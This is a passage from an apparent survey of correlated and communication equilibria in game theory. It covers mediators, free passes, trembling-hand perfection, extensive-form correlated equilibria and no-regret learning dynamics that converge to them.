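Suppose the mediator wants to recommend A or B to player 1 with equal probability, make the same move itself, and have nobody punished. Player 1 gets 0 if she follows the recommendation, but she could get 1 by playing the other move. The mediator removes this gain by telling player 2 to punish her if her move differs from the mediator's.

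The plan is a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 never has to carry out the threat. It also satisfies the condition in Myerson's theorem, because punishing is not codominated when the moves differ. Player 1 may have played C and seen *p*, and a dominated action can justify a punishment if it was played before the punishment. But the plan is not a sequential equilibrium if the mediator can send only recommendations that it expects players to obey.

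The mediator cannot recommend C even by mistake, since player 1 would refuse to play it. If she plays C, she must do so by mistake after hearing "A" or "B". The mediator can then learn her signal only from her report. If one report made punishment less likely than another, she would send that report whichever signal she had seen, so she is honest after both signals only if both reports lead to the same probability of punishment.

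A recommendation to punish therefore cannot help player 2 tell *p* from *n*. Even if he is sure that player 1 played C, he assigns a probability of at most 1/2 to *p*. Punishing lowers his expected payoff by at least 1/2, so he refuses. Player 1 can then ignore the mediator and choose between A and B by tossing her own coin. Her move differs from the mediator's half the time, and her expected payoff is at least 1/2 instead of 0.

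The mediator can solve this problem with one extra message, which Sugaya and Wolitzky call a "free pass". Player 1 learns from it that the mediator will almost certainly ignore her reports and that player 2 will almost certainly not punish her, so she has no reason to lie about what she did or saw.

To generate the beliefs, they let the probability of each mistake depend on a number $k$, which grows without limit:

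| | After "A" or "B" | After a free pass |
|---|---|---|
| How often the mediator sends the message | $1-1/k$ in total, split equally | $1/k$ |
| Player 1's choice | Obeys, but takes each other action with probability $1/k^4$ | A or B equally often, but C with probability $1/k$ |
| The mediator's own move | The same as its recommendation | A or B equally often |
| Advice to player 2 | Punish if the moves differ | Don't punish, but after a report of C and *p*, recommend punishment with probability $1/k$ |

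Now suppose player 2 sees that the moves differ and hears the recommendation to punish. Player 1 may have disobeyed either "A" or "B". Because this could have happened in two ways, its probability is about $2/k^4$.

Alternatively, she may have received a free pass, played C by mistake, seen *p* and reported both honestly, after which the mediator mistakenly recommended punishment. The probability of this is

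$$\frac1k\times\frac1k\times\frac12\times\frac1k=\frac{1}{2k^3}.$$

Player 2's probability that player 1 played C and saw *p* is therefore at least

$$\frac{1/(2k^3)}{1/(2k^3)+2/k^4}=\frac{k}{k+4}.$$

This is about 0.71 when $k=10$ and 0.96 when $k=100$, and it tends to 1 as $k$ grows. In the limit, player 2 is willing to punish, so the threat works, and the free pass has probability zero.

In this example, the mediator could use the message "C" as a code for the free pass, because players who never expect a real recommendation to play C can agree that the message means something else. But Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the example so that the mediator also needs "C" as a real recommendation, and the free pass then requires a new message.

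The revelation principle therefore fails for sequential equilibrium, although for Nash equilibrium it lets theorists consider only cases where players report honestly and obey recommendations. In Myerson's definition, the mediator needs no free pass, because it can recommend punishment by mistake when the signal is *p*, even without having been told the signal.

### The same outcomes with one more message

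The main theorem of Sugaya and Wolitzky shows that the revelation principle still holds for outcomes, although it fails for messages. In any finite multistage game, an outcome is possible in a sequential equilibrium with some communication system if and only if it arises in a sequential communication equilibrium. Implementing such an outcome takes at most one extra message to each player in each period. A theorist can therefore still delete the codominated actions and solve the linear inequalities without constructing any free passes.

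The general proof also needs a background equilibrium, which in this case comes from the game without a mediator. The mediator sends each player a free pass with probability $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and a player who receives one knows that this equilibrium is in use and makes a mistake with probability $\sqrt\varepsilon$. To the other players, this looks like an ordinary mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. Players with free passes report honestly, so the mediator learns enough about their mistakes to direct its own mistakes.

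A player may also receive several unexpected recommendations, and the beliefs that justify obeying one may conflict with those that justify obeying the next. Sugaya and Wolitzky address this by adding an even rarer kind of mistake, in which the mediator sends a stray recommendation but keeps following the background plan. After another surprise, the player concludes that the earlier recommendation was stray and that only the latest reflects a real change of plan. She may regret obeying the earlier recommendation, but she is willing to obey the new one.

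They also define a more permissive concept, *conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, for which the revelation principle holds without extra messages. In games with a mediator, it allows the same outcomes as sequential equilibrium and any concept whose requirements lie between the two, so the choice among them does not affect what a mediator can achieve.

In several common classes of games, honest reports and obeyed recommendations are enough for sequential equilibrium as well:

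- **One player and a mediator.** No other player's deviation can surprise her.
- **Social learning.** Each player acts once, and her payoff depends only on her own action and an unknown state of the world. Changing what one player does after a surprise does not affect the others' incentives.
- **Pure adverse selection.** The players have private information but take no actions, and the mediator chooses the outcome from their reports.
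- **Pure moral hazard.** Payoffs are added up period by period, and earlier events do not affect later payoffs. Finitely repeated games with complete information belong to this class.

The result also holds for a particular equilibrium of any game if no player can be certain from what she observes that another player has deviated. In this case and in the first three classes, every Nash equilibrium outcome is also a sequential equilibrium outcome. In pure moral hazard games, sequential rationality can still eliminate some Nash equilibrium outcomes. But the codominated actions in each period don't depend on what happened earlier, so the mediator doesn't need to ask about past mistakes to make a punishment credible.

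Sugaya and Wolitzky illustrate the limits of these classes with a 2014 model by Kremer, Mansour and Perry, in which a planner encourages people to try a risky option, such as a new driving route to work. The revelation principle holds in the original model because one driver's choice does not affect another's payoff. If drivers choose repeatedly and can cause congestion, the principle may fail, but the theorem about outcomes still applies.

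### If the mediator cannot make mistakes

In all these results, the mediator can make mistakes. Gerardi and Myerson study a mediator that cannot, so players must attribute any surprise to another player. In their games, the players exchange messages with the mediator and then all act at the same time. Gerardi and Myerson call the resulting outcomes *strong sequential communication equilibria*.

This restriction matters only if some combinations of types are impossible, as with the two black cards. If every combination has positive probability, an honest player can explain any recommendation by some possible combination of the others' types, so no recommendation surprises her.

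Even then, nothing is lost with three or more players, because the players' mistakes can replace the mediator's. Each player reports her type and a whole number, which is supposed to be 1. The mediator uses the second-highest number to choose from a list of rules for making recommendations. The first rule is the intended one, and the others reproduce the mistakes that a fallible mediator might have made.

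A single player cannot change the rule by reporting a high number. But a player who receives an unexpected recommendation can believe that two others reported high numbers by mistake and were honest about their types. Gerardi and Myerson make these mistakes much more likely than lies about types, so her beliefs are the same as they would be with a fallible mediator.

With two players, each has only one opponent, and this method fails. In another example with cards, player 1 holds red or black, while player 2 holds red, black or green. Black for player 1 never occurs together with green for player 2, and the other five combinations are equally likely. Player 1 chooses *a*, *b* or *c*, and player 2 chooses *d* or *e*. If both hold black, the payoffs are as follows, again with player 1's first:

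| Player 2's choice | Player 1 plays *a* | Player 1 plays *b* | Player 1 plays *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | −1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| *e* | 2, −3 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

A fallible mediator can give player 1 her highest payoff, 2, in every possible combination of cards, but it must deter player 2 from claiming green when his card is black. He gets 1 by reporting truthfully. If he claims green, he gets 3 when player 1 holds red, so the lie is unprofitable only if he gets −1 when she holds black. The mediator must therefore recommend *a* to player 1 when she reports black and he reports green, even though those reports cannot both be true.

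When player 1 holds black, *a* is optimal for her only if she is certain that player 2 also holds black and will play *e*. A fallible mediator makes this belief possible, because she can think that player 2 honestly reported black and that the mediator mistakenly told her to play *a* while telling him to play *e*. He always hears "*e*" when he reports black, so he suspects nothing and obeys.

An infallible mediator could recommend *a* only in response to an unusual message from player 2. Player 2 would know he had sent it and realise that player 1 might now play *a*. If she does, *d* is better for him than *e*, and against her other actions the two are equally good, so he would play *d*. Player 1 can no longer expect *e*, so she refuses to play *a*, and the threat fails. No system of messages avoids this problem, and player 1 must get less than 2 on average.

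An infallible mediator may also need to accept more messages than there are types. Gerardi and Myerson give an example in which player 2 has three types but needs five messages. After an impossible pair of reports, the mediator makes two different recommendations to player 1. Player 1 is willing to follow one only if he believes the probability of player 2's first type is between 2/3 and 8/9, and the other only if he believes it is between 1/9 and 1/3. If player 2 can report only his type, both recommendations lead to the same belief, so player 1 cannot be willing to follow both. Each extra message is a mistake that one type makes much more often than another, and the mediator can use these messages to move player 1's belief to 3/4 for one recommendation and 1/4 for the other.

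Whether a mediator should be able to err depends on what it represents. A person or organisation that gives advice can make mistakes, and the players may reasonably take this into account. Such mistakes are harder to justify if the mediator is only a metaphor for the information players receive, as in Bayes correlated equilibrium. A faulty signal would then be part of the information itself, and a surprised player should suspect the other players rather than the mediator. Makris and Renou extend their results on information to two versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and their method works for any solution concept with a revelation principle.

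Gerardi and Myerson suggest that allowing the mediator to make mistakes may be simpler for most applications. In games where the mediator only advises, allowing mistakes also gives players more ways to justify a threat. According to *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025), correlated equilibrium does not specify beliefs after events of probability zero, and theorists have used mistakes in the recommendations to fill this gap even in one-shot games.

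### How much should beliefs be able to justify?

In the free-pass example, player 2's explanation of what he sees is rather strained. He believes that three mistakes occurred (a free pass, C and a recommendation to punish), although a single mistake, player 1 disobeying "A" or "B", would also explain it. He believes this only because each of the three mistakes has probability $1/k$, while the single mistake has probability $1/k^4$. Sequential equilibrium permits any such choice of probabilities, as long as they go to zero in the limit.

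This freedom is also a problem in games without a mediator. Cao and Dang note Watson's complaint that it is difficult even to find a suitable sequence of mistakes in a complicated game. Milchtaich (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*. Players have to show that their strategies are optimal, but beliefs about events that never happen can be largely arbitrary. Equilibrium play never tests these beliefs, so they are hard to defend as a self-sustaining convention.

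Milchtaich proposes a stricter concept, *agnostic sequential equilibrium*, which requires strategies to be optimal under every consistent belief system. In the entry game with hidden costs, the threat to fight does not meet this requirement, because the incumbent would accommodate under some consistent beliefs. The equilibrium in which both types enter meets the requirement, because the incumbent then expects entry and has only one consistent belief.

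The concept builds on the principle of parsimony that an explanation for a surprise should include no unnecessary deviations. Kreps and Ramey pointed out in 1987 that a surprised player in a sequential equilibrium may hold beliefs about the past that are incompatible with her assumption that everyone will follow the equilibrium strategies from then on. Milchtaich proves that beliefs based on minimal sets of deviations are always compatible with that assumption, and that every belief allowed in a sequential equilibrium is an average of such beliefs.

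In the free-pass example, the agnostic test would reject the punishment, since player 2 would not punish if he believed that player 1 had merely switched from A to B. But some games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium, so Milchtaich also defines a version that leaves some actions unspecified. This version can still predict a game's outcome if the unspecified actions do not affect what the other players do.

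## Trembling-hand perfection with correlated recommendations

Myerson's sequential communication equilibrium relies on a mediator who receives reports. If the mediator only gives advice, another way to test a threat is to ask whether players would still follow that advice if everyone occasionally made mistakes.

The test comes from Selten's 1975 paper, in which players make every possible move with at least some small probability, if only by mistake. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria of games with such mistakes as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. In the simple entry game, an entrant told to stay out now enters with some probability ε. Fighting then lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by 2ε compared with accommodating, so the incumbent does not fight, however small ε is.

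With a mediator, a definition of trembling-hand perfection must also specify whether players make mistakes in choosing whole strategies or individual moves, and whether those mistakes can depend on the recommendations they received.

### Whole plans or single moves

Suppose player 1 can stay out, which gives each player a payoff of 1, or enter. If she enters, player 2 can take, with payoffs (0, 1), or pass. If he passes, player 1 chooses between Good, with payoffs (2, 2), and Bad, with payoffs (0, 0). She would choose Good, so he should pass and she should enter. Can a mediator instead recommend that she stay out and that he take?

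The recommended plan can survive trembles if each mistake replaces a player's whole strategy. Suppose player 1 mistakenly adopts "enter, then Bad" with probability ε and "enter, then Good" with probability ε², where ε is small. If player 2 gets to move, he is almost certain that player 1 would choose Bad next, so he takes, and player 1 does better to stay out. But if mistakes happen separately at each information set, a player 1 who entered by mistake will still almost certainly choose Good. Player 2 then passes, so the recommended plan fails.

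Separate mistakes have a drawback too. Suppose player 1 must either press one of two buttons or leave the choice to player 2, and both get 1 if the right button is pressed and 0 otherwise. Pressing the right button herself is at least as good as delegating, whatever player 2 would do. But if she thinks she is more likely to make a mistake than he is, she delegates. Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984) avoids this by having players allow for other players' future mistakes but not their own. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium for an n-player extensive form* (2014) describes perfection in the strategic form and perfection in the tree as incompatible.

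Theorists face the same choice with proper equilibria, in which players are much less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) ranks the mistakes at each information set by how much payoff they lose, rather than ranking complete plans.

### Acceptable and predominant equilibria

The first work on mistakes and correlation dealt with games in strategic form. Myerson (1986), in *Acceptable and Predominant Correlated Equilibria*, calls a correlated equilibrium acceptable if it remains stable when every player has a tiny probability of playing any of her actions by mistake. Players' mistakes can be correlated, but mistakes by a larger group must be far less likely than mistakes by a smaller one.

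One of his examples has three players. Player 3 chooses Stop or Go. Stop gives payoffs (3, 3, 1) whatever the others do. After Go, the payoffs depend on the choices of player 1 (rows) and player 2 (columns), who choose at the same time as player 3:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| **Y** | 0, 2, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
| **Z** | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |

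Recommending (Y, Y, Stop) is a correlated equilibrium. But if player 3 mistakenly chooses Go, player 2 gets 0 from Y and would get 2 from X, so he refuses to play Y. Mixing Y and Z does not solve this. When players 1 and 2 both choose from Y and Z, their payoffs sum to 3, but each could get 2 by switching to X. When only one of them chooses Y or Z, that player gets 0 and could get 1 from X. So at least one of them will refuse a recommendation to play Y or Z. The mediator therefore has to recommend X to both, and player 3 then prefers Go. The only acceptable equilibrium is (X, X, Go), with payoffs (1, 1, 2).

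Myerson proves that a correlated equilibrium is acceptable exactly when it gives probability zero to every "unacceptable" action. Weighted inequalities identify these actions, much as they identify codominated actions.

A *predominant* correlated equilibrium survives repeated elimination of unacceptable actions. The small game below shows the difference:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
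| **Top** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

Bottom and Left form an acceptable equilibrium, because player 1 may think that player 2 is more likely to play Right by mistake than Middle. But Right always lowers player 2's payoff, so the first round of elimination deletes it. Top is then never worse than Bottom and sometimes better, so the second round deletes Bottom.

### Perfect correlated equilibrium

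Dhillon and Mertens (1996), in *Perfect Correlated Equilibria*, objected to the beliefs that Myerson's concept allows. Players are not told about their own mistakes, so their beliefs about other players' mistakes can conflict with the information they have. They instead add a correlation device to the game and apply Selten's definition to the enlarged game. A distribution over actions is a perfect correlated equilibrium if a perfect equilibrium of some such enlarged game produces it. Each player's mistakes can depend on the message she received, but players' mistakes are independent of one another given the messages. Every perfect correlated equilibrium is also acceptable.

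The enlarged game may need messages that are not simply recommended actions. Dhillon and Mertens show by example that the revelation principle fails for their concept. A slightly simplified version of a game that Huang, Kline and Man analyse in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* shows why.

Players 1 and 2 each bet on Heads, bet on Tails or pass, while player 3 names one of those two players. Player 3 always gets 0. If players 1 and 2 both bet, player 1 wins when their choices match and player 2 wins when they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −2. If only one of them bets, the bettor gets 0, and the player who passes gets 1 if player 3 named him and 0 otherwise. If neither bets, both get 0.

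The mediator tosses a coin to decide whether player 3 should name player 1 or player 2. It tells the named player to pass and tells the other to play either Heads or Tails, choosing each with equal probability. Suppose player 1 hears "Heads" and player 2 hears "Pass". If player 2 obeys, player 1 gets 0 whatever she does, so only his mistakes matter to her. Playing Heads gives her 1 if he plays Heads by mistake and −2 if he plays Tails by mistake. She will therefore obey only if she thinks he is at least twice as likely to play Heads by mistake as Tails. When she hears "Tails", she will obey only if she thinks Tails is at least twice as likely as Heads. But player 2 hears "Pass" in both cases, so his mistakes cannot depend on what she heard.

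The solution is to let the mediator recommend "Pass" on either a red card or a blue one. Player 2 gets the red card with probability 3/4 when the mediator recommends Heads to player 1, and the blue card with probability 3/4 when it recommends Tails. Suppose he tends to slip into Heads after red and into Tails after blue. If he slips after player 1 hears "Heads", she expects 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1/4 from obeying, compared with 0 from passing. The same method, with the colours swapped, works when player 2 is the one who bets.

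The colours let one player's mistakes be correlated with another's advice, without changing what an obedient player does. In *Message spaces for perfect correlated equilibria*, Chatterji and Govindan (2006) prove that finitely many copies of each strategy always provide enough messages.

Luo, Qiao and Sun (2022), in *A revelation principle for correlated equilibrium under trembling-hand perfection*, make direct recommendations sufficient again by letting each player hold her own beliefs about the others' mistakes and letting those beliefs depend on her message. When player 1 hears "Heads", she can believe that player 2 is prone to play Heads by mistake, and likewise for "Tails". However, these beliefs need not come from a single process of making mistakes.

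### Mistakes by the mediator

Huang and colleagues make the mediator the only source of mistakes, so all players share the same model of possible mistakes. In their correlated perfect equilibrium, the mediator recommends every combination of actions with positive probability, and its mistakes become increasingly rare. As they do, every recommendation in the original plan must remain worth following. The concept excludes weakly dominated strategies, and duplicate strategies do not affect it.

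It also allows (Y, Y, Stop) in Myerson's three-player game. The mediator's mistakes support this plan. When player 2 hears "Y" and player 3 goes, they lead him to believe that player 1 will play X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/11, 3/11 and 7/11. Y and X then both give him an expected payoff of 21/11, so he is willing to obey.

But player 1 would play Z only if she obeyed a mistaken recommendation to play it, and given the same mistakes, she would refuse. If player 3 goes, her expected payoff is 1/3 from Z and 7/3 from Y. The definition doesn't account for this because Z is not part of the original plan. In Myerson's sequential communication equilibrium, a mediator can mistakenly recommend only actions that players will obey. That seems the better rule if players are supposed to be rational after a surprise.

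This also explains why an average of two correlated perfect equilibria may not be one. (Y, Y, Stop) and (Z, Z, Stop) both qualify, but a mediator who mixes them recommends Y and Z regularly, so players 1 and 2 must be willing to obey both. As in Myerson's analysis, at least one of them will refuse.

### Extensive-form perfect correlated equilibrium

None of these concepts was designed for game trees, and applying them to a tree's payoff table can still allow bad advice. Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, start from the EFCE. A plan is an *extensive-form perfect correlated equilibrium* (EFPCE) if obedience is a perfect equilibrium, not just a Nash equilibrium, of the game with envelopes. Players make mistakes independently at each information set.

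Their example begins with player 1 choosing *a* or *b*. After *a*, she chooses *c* or *d* while player 2 chooses *m* or *n*:

| | *m* | *n* |
|---|---|---|
| ***c*** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| ***d*** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

After *b*, player 2 chooses *o*, which gives him 0, or *p*, which gives him 1. Player 1 sees his choice and moves again. After *o*, she gets 1/2 from *e* and 0 from *f*. After *p*, she gets 0 from *g* and 1/2 from *h*.

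Player 1 can secure at least 1 by playing *a* and then *c*, and *b* never gives her more than 1/2, so the mediator must recommend *a*. It can then recommend (*c*, *m*), (*c*, *n*) and (*d*, *m*) with probability 1/3 each, which gives both players 2 on average. When player 1 hears "*c*", she considers *m* and *n* equally likely and expects 1.5 from either *c* or *d*. If player 2 is as likely to slip from *m* to *n* as from *n* to *m*, the two remain equally likely, and she is still willing to obey. Player 2 is in the same position when he hears "*m*".

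In an EFCE, the envelopes for play after *b* could contain *o*, *f* and *g*, because nobody will open them if everyone follows the advice. In an EFPCE, they must contain *p*, *e* and *h*, because player 1 may play *b* by mistake, and each player must then want to follow the advice. The stricter definition rules out only the bad advice in this game, and the outcome is still allowed, but in the entry game it also rules out the outcome in which a threat to fight keeps the entrant out.

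Mistakes over whole plans would not remove *f* or *g* here. A player whose plan starts with *a* never uses the part of her plan that follows *b*, so "*a*, *c*, *f*, *g*" and "*a*, *c*, *e*, *h*" always give the same payoffs. Marchesi and Gatti therefore conclude that Dhillon and Mertens's concept, applied to the strategic form of a tree, does not generally solve the problem.

For the same reason, reduced strategies no longer suffice. Player 1 has 16 complete strategies but only six reduced ones, and a reduced strategy that starts with *a* contains no advice for her moves after *b*. The EFPCE mediator must include advice for those moves that she would want to follow after playing *b* by mistake.

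### Existence and computation

The proof that every game tree with perfect recall has an EFPCE starts with a perfect Nash equilibrium, which Selten showed always exists. Let $\beta(a)$ be the probability of move $a$ in this equilibrium, and let $\beta_t(a)$ be its probability in the $t$-th term of a sequence of error-prone equilibria that converges to this equilibrium. The mediator draws each recommended move independently with probability $\beta(a)$, so a recommendation gives a player no information about the other recommendations.

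Mistakes change how often an obedient player makes each move, so we have to choose their probabilities carefully. Suppose a player who receives different advice plays $a$ by mistake with probability

$$\eta_t(a)=\beta_t(a)-(1-H_t)\,\beta(a),$$

where $H_t$ is the sum of these probabilities at the information set. As long as $H_t$ shrinks slowly enough, they are all positive. The overall probability of $a$ is then $(1-H_t)\beta(a)+\eta_t(a)=\beta_t(a)$. Each player therefore faces the same behaviour as in the error-prone equilibrium, and every recommended move is a best response to it.

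Every EFPCE is an EFCE, because a perfect equilibrium of the game with envelopes is also a Nash equilibrium of that game, which is all that an EFCE requires. Marchesi and Gatti also prove that an EFPCE without correlation is a perfect Nash equilibrium.

Their algorithm finds an EFPCE in time polynomial in the size of the tree, for any number of players and with chance moves allowed. For a given mistake size ε, a linear program describes the plans that players would obey. The program has polynomially many constraints but exponentially many variables, one for every combination of complete strategies. The algorithm solves such programs for particular values of ε and uses the results to find a solution in the limit as ε goes to zero.

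The algorithm avoids listing all the variables by working with the dual program, in which variables and constraints swap roles. The dual has no solution, and the ellipsoid method, a standard procedure, shows this after checking only polynomially many constraints. Each of these constraints corresponds to one combination of strategies, and the original program can be solved using only those combinations.

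The algorithm finds an EFPCE, but not necessarily the one with the highest payoffs. Marchesi and Gatti leave open whether a compact description could make finding the highest-payoff EFPCE practical, even in two-player games without chance. The main obstacle is the need for complete strategies.

### Other ways to make advice credible

*Perfect correlated equilibria in stopping games* (Heller, 2009) later applied trembling-hand perfection to stopping games in which players receive private signals only before the game starts. The resulting approximate equilibrium holds in every sufficiently long finite version of the game, and in the infinite version if players are patient enough. Players can generate the signals by talking among themselves.

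In a subgame perfect correlated equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, the players' choices in each period form a correlated equilibrium of a one-shot game whose payoffs include the value of continuing. Direct recommendations are enough to produce every equilibrium payoff.

*Folk Theorems for Social Learning* adds an autonomous device to a game with no last period and imposes a version of sequential equilibrium. For general game trees, Marchesi and Gatti suggest trying quasi-perfection, under which players would disregard their own future mistakes. They also suggest extending trembling-hand perfection to the strategic-form and agent-form concepts.

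## Equilibria defined by the deviations they rule out

The definitions so far describe a mediator and then check whether players do best by obeying it. Computer scientists often start with the deviations instead. They take a probability distribution $\mu$ over combinations of complete strategies, list the ways a player might deviate from the strategy drawn for her, and call $\mu$ an equilibrium if no deviation on the list would raise her expected payoff.

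Formally, a deviation for player $i$ is a function $\phi$ that replaces each strategy $s_i$ with another strategy $\phi(s_i)$. If $\Phi_i$ is the set of deviations on the list, then for every player $i$ and every $\phi$ in $\Phi_i$ an equilibrium must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[u_i(\phi(s_i),s_{-i})\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[u_i(s)\big].$$

If the list contains every function, the definition gives the strategic-form correlated equilibrium, because the player can react to any detail of her recommended strategy. A shorter list allows more equilibria. If a player has not yet seen a piece of advice when she disobeys, $\phi$ cannot depend on it, so the timing of advice restricts the list.

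### Committing before the advice arrives

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the list contains only constant functions, which ignore the recommendation and always play the same strategy. Forges and Ray illustrate the concept with a game from Moulin and Vial's 1978 paper:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

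Bottom is always worse than Top for player 1, and Centre is always worse than Left for player 2. With those two actions eliminated, Top is always better than Middle, and Left is then better than Right. Players never obey a recommendation to take an eliminated action, so the only correlated equilibrium is (Top, Left), with payoffs (3, 3).

Suppose the mediator picks (Top, Left), (Middle, Centre) or (Bottom, Right) with equal probability, which gives each player 4 on average. If player 1 hears "Bottom", she knows that player 2 will play Right, so she would rather get 4 from Top than 2 from Bottom. But suppose each player must accept or reject the whole plan before hearing anything. If player 1 rejects it, she has to choose one action against an even mixture of Left, Centre and Right. Top and Middle each give her 8/3 on average, and Bottom gives her 1. Player 2 can't get more than 8/3 from a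 fixed action either, so both players accept the plan.

The two concepts coincide if every player has only two actions. Always playing $b$ changes what a player does only when the mediator recommends her other action, so rejecting the plan in favour of $b$ is the same as disobeying that one recommendation.

In a game tree, a coarse definition also has to specify when players commit. In the strategic-form version, they commit once, before play starts. *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm, 2019) introduces the *extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a player decides at each information set whether to accept the recommended move before she sees it. If she refuses, she gets no more recommendations.

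The game between the student and the professor shows the difference. With two signals, let $q$ again be the probability that the bad student's envelope contains the password. The student's expected payoff is then $2+3q$ and the professor's is $8-3q$. If a bad student decides whether to commit after learning her type, she compares $6q$ with the 3 she would get from sending a fixed signal. She commits only if $q$ is at least 1/2, as in an EFCE, so the professor gets at most 6.5.

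If the student commits before she learns her type, she compares $2+3q$ with the payoff from a fixed plan for both types. Any such plan matches the password half the time and gives her $(2+3)/2 = 2.5$, so she commits if $q$ is at least $1/6$, and the professor can get 7.5. At $q=1/6$, a bad student expects only 1 and would get 3 by ignoring the advice, but she has already committed.

Farina and colleagues prove that every EFCE is an extensive-form coarse equilibrium, and that every such equilibrium is a strategic-form coarse equilibrium. For the first inclusion, they sum the EFCE inequalities over the moves that could be recommended at an information set. For the second, they sum the resulting inequalities over the first information sets that a player can reach. In one version of Sheriff, a bargaining game between a smuggler and an inspector, they found that the highest total payoff was 9.08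 in an EFCE, 9.57 in an extensive-form coarse equilibrium, where players commit move by move, and 13.64 in a strategic-form coarse equilibrium, where they commit at the start.

Players can get these gains only if something holds them to their commitment. *Simple Uncoupled No-regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-form Correlated Equilibrium* (2022) describes commitment to a whole plan at the start as unrealistic. That seems right for most long games, although a contract or an automated system might make such commitment possible.

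### The EFCE as a list of trigger deviations

A trigger deviation consists of an information set $I$, a recommendation $a$ that the player might receive there, and a plan for the rest of the game. The player obeys the mediator until she reaches $I$ and receives the recommendation $a$. From then on she ignores the mediator and follows the plan. In the opt-out game, for example, player 1 might enter and play Bottom if the mediator tells her to stay out.

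An EFCE is a distribution under which no player gains from a trigger deviation. This is equivalent to the envelope definition, since $I$ identifies an envelope and $a$ its contents. The extensive-form coarse equilibrium uses "blind" triggers, which take effect when the player reaches $I$, whatever the envelope contains.

### How learning players reach an equilibrium

This way of defining equilibria connects them to learning. Suppose the same players play a game $T$ times, using strategies $s^1,\dots,s^T$. Player $i$'s *regret* for a deviation $\phi$ is the amount she would have gained by applying it in every round:

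$$R_i^T(\phi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(\phi(s_i^t),s_{-i}^t)-u_i(s^t)\big].$$

Suppose a mediator picks a past round at random and recommends the strategies the players used in it. Player $i$'s expected gain from $\phi$ is then $R_i^T(\phi)/T$. So if no player's average regret for any trigger deviation exceeds $\varepsilon$, the record of play is an EFCE to within $\varepsilon$. The players' shared history correlates their choices, so they do not need a real mediator.

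The same argument works for other lists of deviations. Players with low regret for constant deviations approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Foster and Vohra, and then Hart and Mas-Colell, showed more than twenty years ago that in one-shot games, players with low regret for replacing one action with another approach the set of correlated equilibria. For the EFCE, the difficulty was finding a learning rule that keeps regret low for all trigger deviations, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

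*Simple Uncoupled No-regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-form Correlated Equilibrium* solves this with a general method due to Gordon and colleagues. In each round $t$, a player does the following:

1. She chooses a weighted mixture $\phi^t$ of trigger deviations, using a standard learning rule that favours deviations that would have done well so far.
2. She finds a strategy $x^t$ that $\phi^t$ leaves unchanged, so that $\phi^t(x^t)=x^t$, and plays it.
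3. She works out how much each deviation would have earned her if she had applied it to $x^t$, and passes the results to the learning rule.

As an example of the second step in a one-shot game, suppose the mixture replaces action $A$ with $B$ 30% of the time and $B$ with $A$ 10% of the time. The mixture does not change a strategy that plays $A$ with probability 1/4 and $B$ with probability 3/4, because the probability moving from $A$ to $B$ is 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.075 and the probability moving back is 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.075. In a game tree, the algorithm finds such a strategy by working from the top down.

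The method works because the player's strategy already includes the changes that her learning rule suggests. Writing $u^t(x)$ for her payoff from strategy $x$ in round $t$, we have

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u^t(\phi(x^t))-u^t(\phi^t(x^t))\big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u^t(\phi(x^t))-u^t(x^t)\big].$$

The left side is the learning rule's regret for choosing $\phi^t$ instead of $\phi$. Standard learning rules keep this regret low, so the player's regret for $\phi$, on the right side, is also low.

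Total regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, so after $T$ rounds the record of play is, with high probability, an EFCE to within an error proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. The computation per round is polynomial in the size of the tree. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs, but each needs to observe the strategies the others used. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to players who observe less.

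*No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Celli, Marchesi and colleagues, 2020) had already given the first learning procedure that converges to the set of EFCEs. The algorithm uses separate learning rules at each information set. Suppose a player chooses $a$ or $b$ at $I$ and, if she chose $a$, then chooses $c$ or $d$ at $J$. The algorithm picks a move at $I$ first. If it picks $a$, its main rule for $J$ chooses between $c$ and $d$. If it picks $b$, the player will not reach $J$, but another rule still chooses a move there. Without this move, the algorithm could not calculate how much the player would have gained by switching from $b$ to $a$.

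Celli and colleagues proved that the record of play converges to the set of EFCEs with probability one. In tests of up to 10,000 rounds on Battleship, poker variants and the card game Goofspiel, the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/T$, faster than the later guarantee. These results don't determine which EFCE the players approach, and finding the best one is a separate problem.

### A taxonomy of deviations

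The EFCE's list is not the only natural one for a game tree. Morrill and colleagues compare three types of deviation, each of which centres on one information set:

| Deviation | Before the information set | At the information set | Afterwards | Equilibrium that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (another name for a trigger deviation) | Obeys | Disobeys | Follows her own plan | EFCE |
| Action | Obeys | Disobeys | Obeys again | AFCE |
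| Counterfactual | Makes whatever moves lead there | May disobey | Obeys again | Counterfactual correlated equilibrium |

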